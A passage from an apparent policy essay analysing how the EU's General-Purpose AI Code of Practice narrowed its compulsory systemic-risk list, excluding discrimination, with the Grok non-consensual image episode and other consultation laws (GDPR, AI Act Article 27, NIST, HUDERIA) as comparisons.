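|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Compulsory | An open question for participants |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Compulsory | Additional risks to consider |
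| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | An example to draw on | Examples to draw on |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered large-scale illegal discrimination, including the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems" and the spread of discriminatory patterns to products built on a model. That description nearly fits the hiring tool. Signatories would have had to define a level of discrimination they considered unacceptable and justify their choice. The draft excluded intentional misuse, so it would not have covered an employer who deliberately told a chatbot to reject women.

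In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) quote the list in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. It also included privacy, freedom of expression, damage to the environment, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Two of the three were in the drafting process's working group, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staff member. The paper reports that at a workshop for civil society that month, one participant said Europe needed to ask less of AI companies to avoid missing out on innovation.

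### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

The drafters based the change on the legal definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. This can be because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
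- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

The drafters concentrated on the first condition. They did not regard discrimination as a risk specific to the newest models, because software discriminated long before advanced chatbots existed. They accepted that discrimination was serious, but thought that other laws and the AI Act's rules for finished products dealt with it better.

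The Act's lead negotiators disagreed and wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues' summary of the letter, they argued that a systemic risk can result simply from very many people using a model. A group of organisations and academics, including the children's charity 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a similar case in *Civil society's urgent warning*. They added that bias can enter a model during training, before any employer or software firm uses it, and that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company selected.

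*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group whose European office took part in the campaign, looks at whether other laws fill the gap. CDT points out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may have duties under the AI Act, but it can't easily remove a bias that came with the model. The third draft also did not require the model's developer to disclose its bias-detection measures to that firm.

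Industry was also divided over the shorter list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* says the company had objected to the choice of compulsory risks since the first draft. The company wanted developers to be free to concentrate on more immediate problems instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

Judged only by the wording of the definition of systemic risk, the drafters have a reasonable case for leaving out harmful bias and discrimination. The definition gives reach as one reason an impact is significant, but a risk must still meet the condition about capabilities. However, recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, includes harmful bias and discrimination in its explanation of systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the omission.

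Which risks the definition covers depends on what "specific" means. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) considers several readings and calls this part of the definition a conceptual error. On a strict reading, the most advanced models must create a kind of risk that did not exist before. On a looser one, they need only raise an existing risk to a new level. A third reading would include any capability that advanced models have, even an ordinary one such as writing text, but then it would make little sense for the Act to identify high-impact capabilities by benchmark results and computing power.

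The strict reading would exclude too much. Propagandists manipulated people and hackers attacked power grids before chatbots existed, yet manipulation and cyberattacks stayed on the compulsory list. Including them makes sense only if it is enough for AI to raise the level of risk. The same test should apply to discrimination, which would qualify if more capable models discriminate more, or in ways that are harder to detect. CDT cites research in which larger models became better at understanding African American English but also more prejudiced against people who use it. One line of research can't show this for every kind of discrimination, but it is a good reason not to exclude the whole category in advance.

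Virologists and job applicants have no special authority over what a legal phrase means. The chairs were independent experts, but few people would choose a panel of AI specialists to interpret a statute over the objections of the people who negotiated it. The AI Office had warned in the second draft that the definition needed a uniform interpretation and that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines.

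### What the final text requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, divide the work of identifying risks into two tracks. On one track are the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, which every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
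- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes these four as a mandatory floor. On the other track, a company has to search for further risks. Appendix 1.1 names five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their lists. The company analyses each risk on its list and decides whether it meets the three legal conditions.

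This is stronger than "potential consideration", probably partly because of the objections. A company can no longer ignore discrimination, and it must describe its search to the AI Office, but it can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

Suppose a developer knows that thousands of employers use its chatbot to rank applicants. It has to consider discrimination, and might well agree that the impact is significant and could spread widely. But if it decides that older models are just as biased, it can say that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and it then does not have to write a scenario or estimate how many people would lose interviews. It does have to write scenarios for biological attacks and estimate the probability and severity of harm, even if it thinks its chatbot is useless to an attacker.

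At the next stage, the company must define measurable levels of capability for each of the four specified risks to help it decide whether the risk is acceptable. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for discrimination, because a gap in pass rates is a better indicator of the harm than a model's capabilities are.

The Code requires less consultation than went into drafting it. Measure 3.1 lists expert panels and community consultations after the words "such as", which mark them as examples, whereas the chapter uses "including" for a required minimum. A company could therefore rely on web searches and published research, which are on the same list, if it judged them appropriate. Regular dialogue with affected people is likewise one of 11 examples of how to monitor a model after release.

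The chapter normally requires a company to have independent specialists test its model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. It has no equivalent rule for people who may be harmed.

The civil society groups suspected that the chairs were under pressure to cut the Code back so that more companies would sign. The European Commission lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, so the shorter set of compulsory risks did not persuade every large developer to sign, and nobody can know which of the companies that signed would have refused a longer set.

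### The Grok images

From late December 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images without their consent. Many of the images appeared publicly on X, the social network under the same ownership. xAI had signed the Code's safety and security chapter but not its other two.

This was foreseeable. Thirteen months earlier, the first draft had asked participants how the list should treat such images. In March 2025, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that people were already using AI models to build "undressing" apps, which made images of adults and children. Under the final text, xAI had agreed to draw on these examples when it compiled its list of risks.

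Compulsory assessment might have prevented the episode. Because undressing apps already existed, a company could argue that the risk was not specific to the most advanced models and so did not need assessing. Making the images a fifth specified risk would have ruled out that argument. xAI would have had to write a scenario, set a limit and normally let outsiders test the model. A tester could have uploaded a photograph, asked Grok to undress the person in it and discovered the problem within minutes. xAI would then have had to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable.

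But this could have failed at several points. The chapter covers only models classified as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An image generator attached to a chatbot may be a separate, much smaller model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Signatories also set their own criteria for what is acceptable, so a company willing to tolerate the images could have written a lenient limit.

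The most important safeguard may have been in the product, in the decision whether to let users edit a stranger's photograph and post the result. Under the chapter, companies should consider the software in which people will foreseeably use a model, but the main assessment takes place before the model goes on the market, and a company can add an editing button months later.

Compulsory assessment would therefore probably have made the episode less likely, but would not have reliably prevented it. xAI already knew what victims or child-protection groups could have told it about the risk. The problem was how the company chose to respond, and an assessment changes that only if somebody can reject its conclusion.

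The episode also tests the drafters' claim that other laws are better suited to such harms. CDT had warned that the Digital Services Act would miss most AI developers, but the Act did apply here because X is a very large platform. It already required X to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the Commission opened an investigation under it in January 2026. The Act did not stop the images from appearing, but it gave regulators a way to respond.

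In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised images of children. A ban doesn't depend on a company's own estimate of the risk or on the meaning of "specific". It suits this harm because anyone can recognise such an image and no number of them is acceptable.

Discrimination is harder to deal with this way. It is already illegal in hiring, but it becomes visible only when someone compares the results for many people. A duty to measure discrimination could reveal harm that a ban alone would leave hidden, so removing discrimination from the compulsory list is a greater loss than it may seem.

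### Other duties to consult

Several other legal and voluntary instruments deal with consultation more directly than the Code does.

| Instrument | Who should have a say | Must the organisation consult them? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35(9) | People whose data the organisation will use, or their representatives | Yes, "where appropriate" | Internal records, with no duty to publish |
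| EU AI Act, Article 27 and recital 96 | Representatives of affected groups, independent experts, civil society | No, although some organisations must carry out the assessment | Results go to a regulator |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | People outside the project team, including affected communities | No, the framework is voluntary | None required |
| Council of Europe's HUDERIA method | People whose rights the system may affect | No, it is guidance | None required |

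The GDPR comes closest to a binding duty to consult affected people. An organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first assess the impact. Article 35(9) requires it to seek those people's views where appropriate, though it can take commercial interests and security into account. In 2017, guidance from European data protection authorities said that organisations should record their reasons for not seeking people's views or for going against them. This resembles the duty to give reasons that might have helped Amsterdam's Participation Council. But organisations don't have to publish these assessments, so outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone was asked.

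An employer with a new hiring tool would probably have to do such an assessment. It could consult former applicants or a group that represents people returning to work, and it would have trouble arguing that trade secrecy ruled out every possible question. People who might die in an epidemic have no similar claim to be consulted by a chatbot's developer, because the harm to them doesn't depend on anyone using their data.

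Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms those groups could suffer. Consultation appears only in recital 96, which says organisations "could involve" representatives of those groups. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit and insurance. A city that screened welfare applicants with a high-risk system would have to do the assessment, while an ordinary private employer that screened job applicants would not. CDT calls the duty narrow for this reason.

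The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to collect and use feedback from people outside the team that built a system. It recommends consulting affected communities on assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore decide it needs to consult very few people, even though that is when others have the most reason to want a say.

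HUDERIA gives the most practical help. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the method in 2024 for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users identify who may be affected, consider how their own background might limit what they notice, and decide what they want from the consultation before choosing how to consult. They judge severity partly by how many people a harm would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. A team using these steps for the hiring tool would have to consider applicants before settling on a definition of harm. A team could also use the steps to plan a citizens' jury on epidemic risk, where neither the GDPR nor Article 27 would require the developer to consult anyone.
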